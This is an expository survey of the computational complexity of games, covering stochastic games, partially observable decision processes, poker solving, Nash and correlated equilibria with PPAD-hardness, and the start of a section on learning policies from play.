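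Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, overcame this in November. They write each number as a sum of a few powers of two, some with minus signs, and store only the exponents. For example, 1/2 − 2^(−2^n) has two terms. A computer can add, subtract, multiply and compare such numbers exactly in polynomial time.

A proof of an approximate value gives a policy for each player and, for every position, a lower bound L and an upper bound U, each holding when one of those policies is fixed. The checker applies the value equations once. If L does not fall and U does not rise, the true values lie between them. Showing that short bounds always exist was hard. Rounding down each true value separately can fail, because two values may differ by less than the rounding error, and the rounded numbers may then violate the inequalities the checker tests.

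Asadi and Chatterjee instead sort the true values and round the gaps between adjacent values, shrinking the lower gaps by a slightly larger factor than the higher ones. This makes each rounded value a convex function of the true value. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so the inequalities still hold after rounding.

Approximating the value, for targets and for long-run averages, is therefore in TFNP, the class of search problems where a solution always exists and is easy to check. If the value is known to be more than ε away from some threshold, deciding whether it is above or below that threshold is in NP ∩ coNP, which was also the status of Condon's problem before November. These results do not imply a polynomial-time algorithm, and the fixed-point search does not provide one because it would have to work with exponentially many digits.

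### Comparing the value with a threshold exactly

Deciding exactly whether the value is at least 1/2 looks considerably harder. It was already known to be at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem that arises in geometry when comparing the lengths of paths. Whether that problem is in NP has long been open. Asadi and Chatterjee strengthened this bound by showing that the decision is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of determining whether a given sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, ends in a positive number. Starting from 2, forty squarings give a number with about a trillion binary digits, so a computer cannot simply carry out the operations.

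The proof makes games do arithmetic. When both players have to randomize, a table with entries a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row has the value

(ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c),

which contains products of the entries. For two numbers x and y between −1 and 1, for example, this table has the value −xy:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 + x + y | x − y − 1 |
| Bottom | y − x − 1 | 1 − x − y |

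Asadi and Chatterjee build a position whose value is the product of two other positions' values, up to a factor of 1/8, and other positions that average values and change their signs. They represent each number in PosSLP as the ratio of two values, because these numbers can be enormous while values in a game stay small. Their result holds even for games without chance in which each player has two moves. The exact question also has an upper bound of PSPACE, because it reduces to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a system of polynomial equations and inequalities.

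### One player who cannot see the position

A player can lack information even without an opponent. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), one player plays against chance but does not see the position. After each move she receives an observation, whose probability depends on the position. She can summarize everything she knows in a *belief*, which gives the probability of each position given all her moves and observations so far.

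If she makes move a and then observes o, her new belief in position t is proportional to

O(o | t) · Σ p(t | s, a) · b(s),

where b is her old belief, p gives the probabilities of the next position, O gives the probability of the observation, and the sum runs over all positions s. Dividing by the total over all t makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and its owner is 90 percent sure that it works. Each day a working machine breaks with probability 0.1, and a broken one stays broken. After another day, before any inspection, she should be 81 percent sure that it works. She then inspects an item, which is faulty with probability 0.1 if the machine works and 0.5 if it is broken. If the item is faulty, the two cases have weights 0.81 · 0.1 = 0.081 and 0.19 · 0.5 = 0.095, so the probability that the machine is broken is 0.095/0.176, or 54 percent. If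 the item is sound, that probability is 11.5 percent.

The beliefs can serve as the positions of a new MDP in which she sees everything. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so she cannot write one inequality for each, as in the linear program for ordinary MDPs. If only k moves remain, there are finitely many plans to compare, each specifying a move for every possible series of observations. Edward Sondik used this fact in 1971 to compute the value as the largest of finitely many linear functions of the belief, one for each plan. With two possible moves and two possible observations at each turn, a plan for five turns contains 31 decisions, so there are about two billion plans, and for ten turns there are 2^1023.

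### Why hidden positions are hard even with a deadline

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the number of moves is at most the number of positions. Their proof turns the quantified formula game into a game against chance, and the earlier formula

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

can illustrate it. At the start, chance secretly picks one of the three clauses. The player then sets x, a coin sets y while she watches, and she sets z. She wins if the secret clause is true.

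She never learns which clause chance picked, so to win with certainty she has to make all three clauses true for both values of y. She can do this exactly when the formula is true. Each position only has to include the chosen clause, whether it is true yet and which variable comes next, so tens of thousands of positions are enough for a formula with 200 clauses and 100 variables. Formula games in which the players see everything need exponentially many positions, because each one has to include the value of every variable set so far.

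A player who sees nothing faces an easier problem. Her plan is a single list of moves, short enough to serve as a proof, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this case is only NP-complete. With partial observations, a plan may need a different move after each of exponentially many histories. Fast algorithms could still exist for the first case if P = NP, and for the second if P = PSPACE.

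### Why no algorithm works without a deadline

If the number of moves is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every POMDP, however long it runs. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Condon proved in 1999, with a fuller account in 2003, that it is *undecidable* whether a player can reach a goal with a probability above a given threshold. Their proof relies on no unproven assumption.

Their proof starts from *probabilistic finite automata*, machines with finitely many states that read a word one letter at a time and move to a random next state after each letter. Deciding whether such a machine accepts any word with probability above 1/2 amounts to solving a POMDP without observations, in which the letters are the player's moves, the machine's state is the hidden position, and one extra move submits the word.

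With coins, a machine with few states can compare numbers that it could never store. Suppose that it reads m letters a followed by n letters b and has to check whether m = n. It can use a trick of Rūsiņš Freivalds and run two lotteries. For the first, it picks one of the two blocks at random and tosses two coins for each letter in it. For the second, it tosses one coin for each letter in both blocks. It wins a lottery if every toss comes up heads, which has probability

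(4^(−m) + 4^(−n))/2 for the first and 2^(−(m+n)) for the second.

These are equal if m = n. Otherwise the first is larger by a factor of at least 5/4. For m = 3 and n = 4, they are 5/512 and 4/512. Tossing ten times as many coins raises the factor to more than 500.

The player can now try to convince the machine that some computer program eventually stops. She writes out a complete record of the program's run, encoding the contents of its memory as the lengths of blocks, and the machine uses the two lotteries to check that each length follows from the one before. A lottery wins on a copy of the record only if it wins at every comparison in that copy. This almost never happens, so she writes the record out again and again until there have been seven copies on which exactly one lottery won. The machine rejects if the first lottery won all seven.

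If the program stops and the record is correct, the lotteries are equally likely to win, and the machine rejects with probability 1/128. If the program never stops, every complete record contains a mistake. The first lottery is then so much more likely to win that the machine accepts with probability below 2 percent. Deciding whether the player can win more than half the time would therefore reveal whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. Because her chances in the two cases are so far apart, no algorithm can even approximate her best chance to within 0.4. Condon and Richard Lipton established a gap of this kind for the automata in 1989.

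### Restrictions that help

Discounting makes approximation possible, although comparing the exact value with a threshold is still undecidable. An algorithm can ignore moves in the distant future because they matter very little. But for an error of one millionth at γ = 0.9, it has to look about 132 moves ahead, and there are far too many plans of that length to try them all.

Practical programs therefore look for good plans at a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced a widely used method of this type in 2003 and tested it on a pursuit problem with 870 positions. A dense enough sample guarantees a small error, but the number of beliefs required can grow exponentially with the number of positions.

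Another option is to ask only whether the player can reach the goal with probability 1. The answer depends on which positions she believes are possible, not on their exact probabilities. A game with n positions has at most 2^n sets of possible positions, so an algorithm can list them. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it is decidable but provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Informative observations help more. Dima Burago, Michel de Rougemont and Anatol Slissenko showed in 1996 that if each observation leaves only a fixed number of possible positions, an algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal in polynomial time. In 2022, Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi allowed every position to remain possible and required only that clearly different beliefs lead to clearly different observation probabilities.

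Old observations then soon become irrelevant, and a player can do almost as well by remembering only a short stretch of recent history. This gives a quasipolynomial algorithm. Their matching lower bound assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it no longer holds as they stated it. (A player who also has to discover the probabilities from experience faces a further problem.)

### Hidden cards and bluffing

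A player's belief about the hidden state depends on how the opponent plays. In a very small poker game, two players each put one chip in the pot, and the first player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She looks at it and either folds, losing her chip, or bets a second one. If she bets, the second player must decide, without seeing the card, whether to fold or call with a second chip of his own. If he calls, she wins two chips with the high card and loses two with the low one.

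Backward induction can't determine his best move, because that move depends on what she would have done with a card she may not have. He should call if she often bets with the low card and fold if she rarely does. Suppose she bets with probability h on a high card and l on a low one. Her average gain is (3h − l − 2)/2 if he calls and h + l − 1 if he folds. Maximizing the smaller of the two is a linear program, with the solution h = 1 and l = 1/3. So she should always bet with a high card and bluff with one low card in three, and he should call two bets in three. Her average gain is then 1/3 of a chip. If she never bluffed, or always did, he could reduce it to zero.

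Von Neumann's theorem covers all such games, but its table needs a row for every unrandomized policy. The *sequence form* avoids the table by using one variable for each sequence of her own moves. The variable x(bet, raise), for instance, is the probability that she bets and later raises, assuming that the cards and her opponent give her the chance. If she can answer his reply by raising, calling or folding, the variables satisfy

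x(bet, raise) + x(bet, call) + x(bet, fold) = x(bet).

Each line of play then contributes its payoff multiplied by the probability of the cards, by one of her variables and by one of his. If her variables are fixed, finding his best reply is a linear program, and duality turns the whole game into a single linear program. With 50 possible cards and one two-way decision, she needs only 100 variables, whereas the table would have 2^50 rows. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel used this method in the 1990s to solve two-player zero-sum game trees in time polynomial in the size of the tree. I. V. Romanovskii had published the same idea in Russian in 1962, but it went largely unnoticed.

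### Players who forget and partners who cannot talk

The sequence form requires *perfect recall*, meaning each player remembers everything she has seen and done. Otherwise one decision could follow several different sequences of her own moves, and the equations above would no longer describe a policy. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that, without perfect recall, solving the game is NP-hard.

A game with a single forgetful player shows why. Chance picks a clause of a 3-SAT formula. The player sees the clause and names one of its three conditions, such as "x is false". She then forgets everything except the name of the variable and has to say whether it is true or false. She wins if her answer agrees with the condition she named. To be certain of winning, she has to give the same answer about x every time, because she cannot remember which clause she saw. Her answers then give each variable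 a fixed value, so she can be certain of winning exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. The game tree is small, with only 600 endings for a formula of 100 clauses.

People rarely forget this much, but a team can have the same problem. Two bridge partners share one goal, and together they act like a single player who forgets one hand whenever she plays from the other. In a *decentralized POMDP*, several cooperating players act on the same hidden position, and each receives only her own observations.

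Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that finding a good joint policy is NEXP-complete, even for two players with a deadline. NEXP is like NP, except that the proofs may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Because NEXP contains EXPTIME, the result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproven assumption. A single player with the same deadline can solve her problem using only polynomial memory.

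The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to cover a board of 2^n by 2^n squares with tiles of a few types, following rules about which types may be adjacent. Each player receives the coordinates of one square, one bit at a time, and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's square. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile. If their squares are adjacent, their tiles must follow the adjacency rules.

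The players can be certain of success only if their policies describe a correct tiling of the whole board. For n = 20, the board has about 10^12 squares, but each player receives only 40 bits. The game needs few positions because it checks only a few randomly chosen features of the coordinates each time. The players don't know which features it will check, so they have to be ready for all of them.

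### Solving a real poker game

The sequence form applies to two-player poker because the game has perfect recall. The difficulty is the size of the game tree. In 2005, Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used linear programming to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified poker game invented for research, whose tree has 3.1 billion positions. They reduced the linear program from 91 million rows to 1.2 million by merging strategically equivalent hands.

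Heads-up limit hold'em is a form of poker that people play, with two players and fixed bet sizes. A player must act in 3.19 × 10^14 possible situations, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging hands that differ only by an exchange of suits, which was too many for the linear program. Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin solved the game in 2015 using counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly plays two policies against each other.

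For each decision, the method keeps a running total of how much better each move would have done than the policy it used. It then chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the policies used approaches an optimal one. Tammelin's variant resets negative totals to zero, so it can quickly start choosing a previously bad move again once that move becomes good.

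The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, or about 900 years on a single core. It ran for 1,579 rounds and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space. The resulting policy is not exactly optimal, since a perfect opponent could win 0.000986 big blinds per hand from it on average. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years could not reliably tell an edge that small from luck. The calculation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand.

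If players may bet any amount in two-player Texas hold'em, the number of situations rises to about 10^161 for one standard choice of stakes. No computer could store a table with a row for each. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at this game by solving a simplified version in advance and working out finer detail during play.

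## Several players with different interests

The poker programs could aim for a single optimal policy because one player's loss was the other's gain. With a third player at the table, or in a negotiation that can benefit both sides, no such value exists. Suppose two drivers reach a narrow bridge at the same moment and each can wait or go. The first number in each entry is her payoff and the second is his:

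| | He waits | He goes |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| She goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* consists of one policy for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own policy. This game has three: she goes and he waits, he goes and she waits, or each waits with probability 2/3. In the third, each driver gets 14/3 on average from either waiting or going, so neither gains by changing.

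In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the same payoffs, and a player can choose any optimal policy without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. In the drivers' game, however, if each driver follows the equilibrium they prefer, both go and get nothing.

### Nash's theorem

In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomize, however many players there are. A proof he published a year later uses a map on lists of probabilities. For each move a, let g(a) be what the player would gain by always playing a instead of following her current policy, or zero if she would gain nothing. The map replaces the probability x(a) with

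(x(a) + g(a)) / (1 + Σ g(b)),

where the sum runs over all of that player's moves b.

In an equilibrium all gains are zero, so the map changes nothing. Conversely, suppose the map changes nothing. Every player uses at least one move that does no better than her average, so the gain for that move is zero. Its probability x is positive and satisfies x = x/(1 + Σ g(b)), so all her gains must be zero. The fixed points of the map are therefore exactly the equilibria. L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, because the map is continuous and never leads outside the set of possible probabilities.

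Shapley's value equations also describe a fixed point, but their map is a contraction, so it has only one. Nash's map has three fixed points in the bridge game, so it can't be a contraction, and applying it repeatedly may not converge. The search that solved Condon's games in November 2026 doesn't work either, because it uses the contraction property to determine which directions are reliable.

### The end of a line

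One proof of Brouwer's theorem does contain a method for finding an approximate fixed point. For a continuous map from a triangle to itself, the method is to cut the triangle into tiny triangles, colour every corner red, green or blue according to the rough direction in which the map moves it, and look for a tiny triangle with all three colours. The map moves that triangle's corners in three incompatible directions, so there must be a point nearby that it hardly moves.

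One can find such a triangle by treating every edge with one red end and one green end as a door. A tiny triangle with a door has a second one unless its third corner is blue. Someone who enters from outside and always leaves by the other door therefore has only one possible route and never visits the same triangle twice. The walk ends in a three-coloured triangle or back outside. Because the map sends no point outside the large triangle, the colours can be chosen so that the number of outer doors is odd. Each walk that comes back out uses two of these doors, so at least one walk ends inside.

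Christos Papadimitriou based a complexity class on arguments of this kind in 1994. The input to the problem End-of-the-Line is two short programs that act on strings of n bits. For each string, one program outputs a candidate successor and the other a candidate predecessor. An arrow leads from u to v if v is the candidate successor of u and u is the candidate predecessor of v. Every string then has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form lines and loops. The string of all zeros starts a line, and the task is to find any other end of a line.

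With three bits, the arrows might be

- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110,
- 010 → 100,
- 001 → 111 → 001.

The correct answers are 110, 010 and 100. At least one answer always exists, because the line from 000 has to end somewhere. Each step along the line is quick to compute, but with 100 bits the line can pass through 10^30 strings. A solver does not have to follow the line from the string of zeros, since any end will do. Papadimitriou showed that finding the end of the line from the string of zeros is PSPACE-complete. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line.

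The walk through the doors is a problem of this type, with tiny triangles in place of strings. A higher-dimensional version shows that finding an equilibrium is in PPAD. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so the problem is to find an approximate equilibrium to a given number of digits.

### Building a game from a line

In *Pure-Circuit* (2022), Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues credit two teams with proving that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved it for games with more than two players, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then proved it for two-player games.

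The proof first represents the lines of an End-of-the-Line problem as thin tubes inside a cube. It then defines a continuous map that pushes points in the tubes along them and all other points in one fixed direction. The map leaves a point almost still only near the end of a tube, except the end that represents the string of zeros, where no point stays almost still. Anyone who finds an almost still point has therefore solved the original problem.

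The next step in the proof is to express the map as a *generalized circuit*, the intermediate problem that Chen, Deng and Teng introduced. Its variables are numbers between 0 and 1, and each is the output of a gate that performs an operation such as adding, subtracting or comparing. Unlike in an ordinary circuit, the gates may form loops, so the map's output can be fed back in as its input. Numbers that satisfy every gate give a fixed point of the map. For example, a gate that computes 1 − z from its own output z is satisfied by z = 1/2, but not by z = 0 or z = 1.

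A game can do the same arithmetic. Each variable becomes a player with two moves, and its value is the probability that the player chooses the second. An extra player, W, forces z = x + y. W earns z on average from the first move and x + y from the second, and player Z earns 1 for choosing the same move as W. If z were less than x + y, W would always choose the second move, so Z would too, and z would be 1. This is possible only if x + y is greater than 1. If z were greater than x + y, both would always choose the first move, and z would be 0. This is impossible because x + y cannot be negative. So in every equilibrium z equals x + y, or 1 if x + y is greater than 1.

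This game has a very large number of players, but two players can take over all their roles. The first represents the variables and the second represents the assistants, and each picks one role and a move for it. They also make a side bet in which one tries to guess the other's role and the other tries to avoid a match, which makes both spread their choices almost evenly across the roles. How often the first player picks each move in a variable's role then gives that variable's value.

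Because the spread is only almost even, the gates must tolerate small errors. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, determined how large the errors can be. If each gate may be off by a constant below 1/6, solving the circuit is PPAD-complete, and at 1/6 or above it takes polynomial time. (At 1/2 it is trivial, since setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies all the gates.)

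Their hardness proof starts from a problem that Deligkas and colleagues introduced, where every variable is 0, 1 or undecided. Leaving every variable undecided would satisfy ordinary logic gates. The problem therefore includes a gate with two outputs, both of which copy the input if it is 0 or 1. If the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

### How much PPAD-hardness proves

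A computer can quickly check a proposed end of a line, so if P = NP, every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. These problems might have such algorithms even if P ≠ NP, so PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

Researchers do not expect to prove that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard, because a proof would imply NP = coNP, as it would for Condon's games. A reduction would turn even an unsatisfiable formula into a game with an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. The same argument applies to every search problem that always has a short, easily checked solution.

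Membership in PPAD is weak evidence that a problem is hard, because Condon's games were in PPAD and turned out to be easy. PPAD-completeness is stronger evidence, since a fast algorithm for equilibria would also find approximate fixed points of every continuous map that a short program can compute. Cryptography gives another reason to expect hardness. In 2021 Ruta Jawale, Yael Tauman Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang proved that PPAD contains hard problems if a strong assumption about "learning with errors" is true. Many encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on learning with errors being hard.

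An equilibrium with a required payoff may not exist, so the argument about NP and coNP does not apply to the search for one. Ummels and Wojtczak report in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved it NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives the first player at least a given payoff.

One construction turns a logical formula with n variables into a game between two players. Each player names a variable, a clause of the formula, or a condition such as "x is false", or else opts out. If both opt out, they are in equilibrium but get almost nothing. If some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula, there is a better equilibrium, in which each player names one of the assignment's n conditions at random and gets n − 1.

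Each player may be able to gain by naming a variable or a clause instead of a condition. Naming a variable yields a payoff of n, or 0 if the opponent's condition is about that variable. This averages n − 1 if the opponent names conditions about every variable equally often, and more for any variable that comes up less often than the others. Naming a clause yields n, or 0 if the opponent's condition satisfies the clause. This beats n − 1 exactly when the opponent's conditions never satisfy the clause. So an equilibrium that gives each player n − 1 exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

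### Approximate equilibria

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own policy. Two players can easily reach ε = 1/2. The first player picks any move i, the second picks a best reply j to i, and the first picks a best reply k to j. The second player always plays j, while the first plays i and k with probability 1/2 each. Neither can gain more than 1/2, because each player's move is a best reply to the other's at least half the time.

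*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) reports that better polynomial-time methods now achieve guarantees of about 0.31 for two players and 1/2 for three. The guarantees worsen as the number of players grows, approaching 1, which any choice of policies achieves.

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a quasipolynomial algorithm for any fixed ε. Suppose we draw k random moves from each player's policy in an exact equilibrium, and each player then chooses uniformly from their own sample. If the players have N moves each and k is a large enough multiple of (log N)/ε², every move earns almost the same against the sample as against the original policy, so some pair of samples is an ε-approximate equilibrium. The algorithm can find such a pair without the exact equilibrium by trying all pairs of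 samples, which takes time N^(c · (log N)/ε²) for some constant c. With the constants in the original proof, each sample has about 8,300 moves when N = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

This works only when ε is a fixed amount on the payoff scale. If ε shrinks like one over a power of N, the problem is PPAD-complete again. Daskalakis proved in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* that the problem is also PPAD-complete for constant ε if the error is measured relative to the players' payoffs.

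Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that the 2003 algorithm is close to the best possible, under an assumption called ETH for PPAD. The assumption is that End-of-the-Line takes time 2^n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, when the two programs have total length n. If it holds, then for some small fixed ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows. Under the same assumption, Deng and colleagues extended the bound to every fixed ε below 1, if the game has enough players.

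The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) did not disprove ETH for PPAD. Finding the end of a line can be translated into 3-SAT, so the new 3-SAT algorithms apply to it. But they save only logarithmic factors in the exponent, and as Deng and colleagues point out, ETH for PPAD already allows for those. It is still a stronger assumption than the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), because any algorithm that violated SH would also find ends of lines faster than ETH for PPAD allows.

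### Almost everybody almost happy

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein reached the same bound a year before Rubinstein's proof, in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), with a simpler proof that needed a further conjecture. They start from a game with two groups of m small players. Each small player has two moves and interacts with only a few members of the other group, and finding an equilibrium takes about 2^m time. They then replace each group with one big player, who picks a block of √m small players from the group and a move for each of them. Two random blocks of this size have a good chance of containing a pair that interact, just as two people in a small crowd are likely to share a birthday.

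If m = 10,000, each big player has 100 blocks with 2^100 settings each, so N is about 1.3 × 10^32. An algorithm that took N^(log₂ N) steps, or about 2^11,400, would be roughly as slow as the 2^10,000 steps that the small players' game requires. A polynomial-time algorithm for the big game would take far fewer steps than that requirement allows.

The weak point is that each small player hardly affects a big player's payoff, so an approximate equilibrium of the big game can leave a small fraction of the small players with very bad moves. The proof therefore works only if it is hard to find good moves for even nearly all of the small players. The *PCP for PPAD* conjecture states that for some fixed ε and δ, it is PPAD-hard to find policies under which all but a fraction δ of the players can gain at most ε by changing their own policy. It is named after the PCP theorem, a similar result for NP,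 which states that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those where every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. Rubinstein's 2016 proof did not need the conjecture because it used techniques behind the PCP theorem directly.

OpenAI's manuscript *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD*, part of the *OpenAI Math Collection* of October 2026, proves the conjecture. "Quasilinear" means the reduction lengthens the input by only logarithmic factors. This matters because a reduction that squared the length would weaken a lower bound on running time from 2^n to 2^√n.

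The theorem removes one of the two assumptions behind a sharper bound for shrinking ε, which now needs only ETH for PPAD. Golowich (2026) had proved this bound in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, showing that the exponent (log N)/ε² in the 2003 algorithm's running time is essentially optimal as long as ε is much larger than 1/√N. The proof uses large blocks for one player and small ones for the other, because blocks of equal size give an exponent of only (log N)/ε.

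Results about markets no longer depend on the conjecture either. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) had shown that finding prices at which every buyer gets a nearly optimal bundle of goods would be PPAD-hard if the conjecture held.

However, the problem is no longer hard when a large fraction of players may be dissatisfied or a large fraction of gates may be violated. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos gave a polynomial-time algorithm for generalized circuits when the solution may violate any fixed fraction of the gates above 1/5.

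### Following a traffic light

A traffic light would solve most of the drivers' problem. In a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a combination of moves at random from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player their move. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey.

Suppose the light tells both drivers to wait with probability p, and tells only one of them to go with probability r for each driver. A driver who is told to wait should obey if

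6p + 2r ≥ 7p,

that is, if p ≤ 2r. A driver who is told to go knows that the other will wait, and obeys. The best choice is p = 1/2 and r = 1/4, which gives each driver 5.25 on average, compared with 14/3 when they randomize independently.

The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are all linear in the probabilities of the combinations, so linear programming can find one in time polynomial in the size of the table. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium contain products of the players' probabilities, because the players randomize independently.

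The table of policies for a game tree may be exponentially larger than the tree. Cheval, Horn and colleagues studied equilibria in which a mediator recommends a whole policy before play begins. In November they proved, in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026), that finding such an equilibrium is in PPAD for any number of players with perfect recall. Their method computes a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, then keeps relatively few combinations of policies and reweights them so that every possible gain from disobeying stays the same. A linear program then makes the equilibrium exact. For a tree with 100 endings, 9,901 combinations are always enough.

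Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem or proved it PPAD-hard, except with a limit on the number of combinations. It is much harder to decide whether some equilibrium of this type gives the players a total payoff above a threshold. Florian Horn proved that problem EXPTIME-hard in 2026, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm.

### When play returns to the same position

Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman described a game in 2005 that shows what goes wrong when play continues. A token is at A, where she moves, or at B, where he moves. Either player can keep the token in place or send it to the other position. The discount factor is 3/4, and the moves pay as follows:

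| | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the token at A | 1 | 0 |
| She sends it to B | 0 | 3 |
| He keeps the token at B | 3 | 1 |
| He sends it to A | 0 | 0 |

If he always keeps the token, she should send it to him. If she always sends it, he should send it back so that she can reward him again. But if he sends it back, she should keep it, and if she keeps it, so should he. The players therefore have no equilibrium in positional policies. A *stationary* policy also depends only on the current position, but it may randomize. In the only stationary equilibrium, she sends the token with probability 2/3 and he sends it with probability 5/12.

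Finding stationary equilibria is hard in general, even if a mediator can coordinate the players. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, each player decides whether to obey the mediator before hearing any recommendations, which makes the equilibrium condition easier to satisfy than in Aumann's version. For a one-shot game given as a payoff table, a linear program again finds such an equilibrium quickly. But in 2022 Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a stochastic game is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns and a fixed discount factor and approximation error.

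When players take turns, only one moves at each position, so a stationary policy leaves a mediator nothing to coordinate. The stationary coarse correlated equilibria are therefore just the stationary Nash equilibria. Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford proved in the same year that finding stationary Nash equilibria of discounted games is in PPAD, and that it is PPAD-hard even when the players take turns.

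Policies that also depend on the time avoid this difficulty. Suppose the players ignore everything after T moves. The values with one move left determine the equilibrium with two moves left, and so on. In the example, both players keep the token with one move left. With two left, she sends it and he keeps it. With three, both send it, with four only he does, and with five both keep it again. The best moves keep changing as T grows, so the procedure never settles on a stationary policy. Stopping after 100 moves still gives a very good approximation, because everything later is worth at most 12 · (3/4)^100, or about 4 × 10^(−12).

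If the players move simultaneously, solving one linear program for each position and time step finds a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a stationary policy must be consistent with the values it produces. When one player is indifferent between moves at a position, a tiny change in the values can switch her move and make the other player's payoff jump by a large amount. In a zero-sum game, the other player would be indifferent too, which is why Shapley's map is a contraction.

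### Choosing among equilibria in stochastic games

Ummels and Wojtczak studied a version of Condon's game for any number of players, in which each sink determines who wins. An equilibrium always exists and an algorithm can find one, but the algorithm may return one in which everyone loses even when there is another in which everyone wins. They therefore asked whether a given game has an equilibrium in which a chosen player wins with probability 1.

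The complexity of the question depends on which policies the players may use. With positional policies, the question is NP-complete. With stationary ones, it is NP-hard and in PSPACE. If policies may depend on the whole history but may not randomize, it is undecidable. The undecidability proof constructs a game that simulates a computer program, storing the values of the program's counters in the players' probabilities of winning.

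Memory matters because it lets players make threats. In one of their three-player games, the chosen player wins with certainty in an equilibrium where the other two continue on their first visit to a position and leave on the second. The chosen player always loses in every stationary equilibrium of that game.

Ummels and Wojtczak left open the case where policies may use both history and chance. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) lists this case as undecidable too, even when payoffs come only at the end of the game. The undecidability depends on players maximizing their average payoff. The problem is NP-complete if all players are extremely risk-averse, and in P if all are extremely risk-seeking.

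## Learning a good policy from play

Every method described so far takes the rules as its input. *Reinforcement learning* is the study of how to find a good policy by playing, without being given the rules. The number of games a learner needs to play is the *sample complexity*. The learner also needs enough computing time to turn its observations into a policy. A method that requires the rules may be useless to a learner that doesn't have them. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls this the most common source of confusion in the area.

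### A combination lock

In a simple game with 50 steps, a player chooses between two moves at each step. One move leads to the next step and the other ends the game with no reward. A player who makes all 50 correct moves receives a reward of 1. If she knows the rules, she can find the correct moves at once by backward induction. If she doesn't and picks moves at random, she succeeds with probability 2^(−50), so she needs about 10^15 games on average. At a million games per second, that takes 36 years. Changing her policy only when she receives a reward doesn't help, because she receives none before her first success.

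*Optimistic exploration* solves the lock easily. The player assumes that any move she has not yet tried leads to the full payoff. If a move loses the game, she never repeats it. Each lost game therefore eliminates one of the 50 wrong moves, so she wins by the 51st game.

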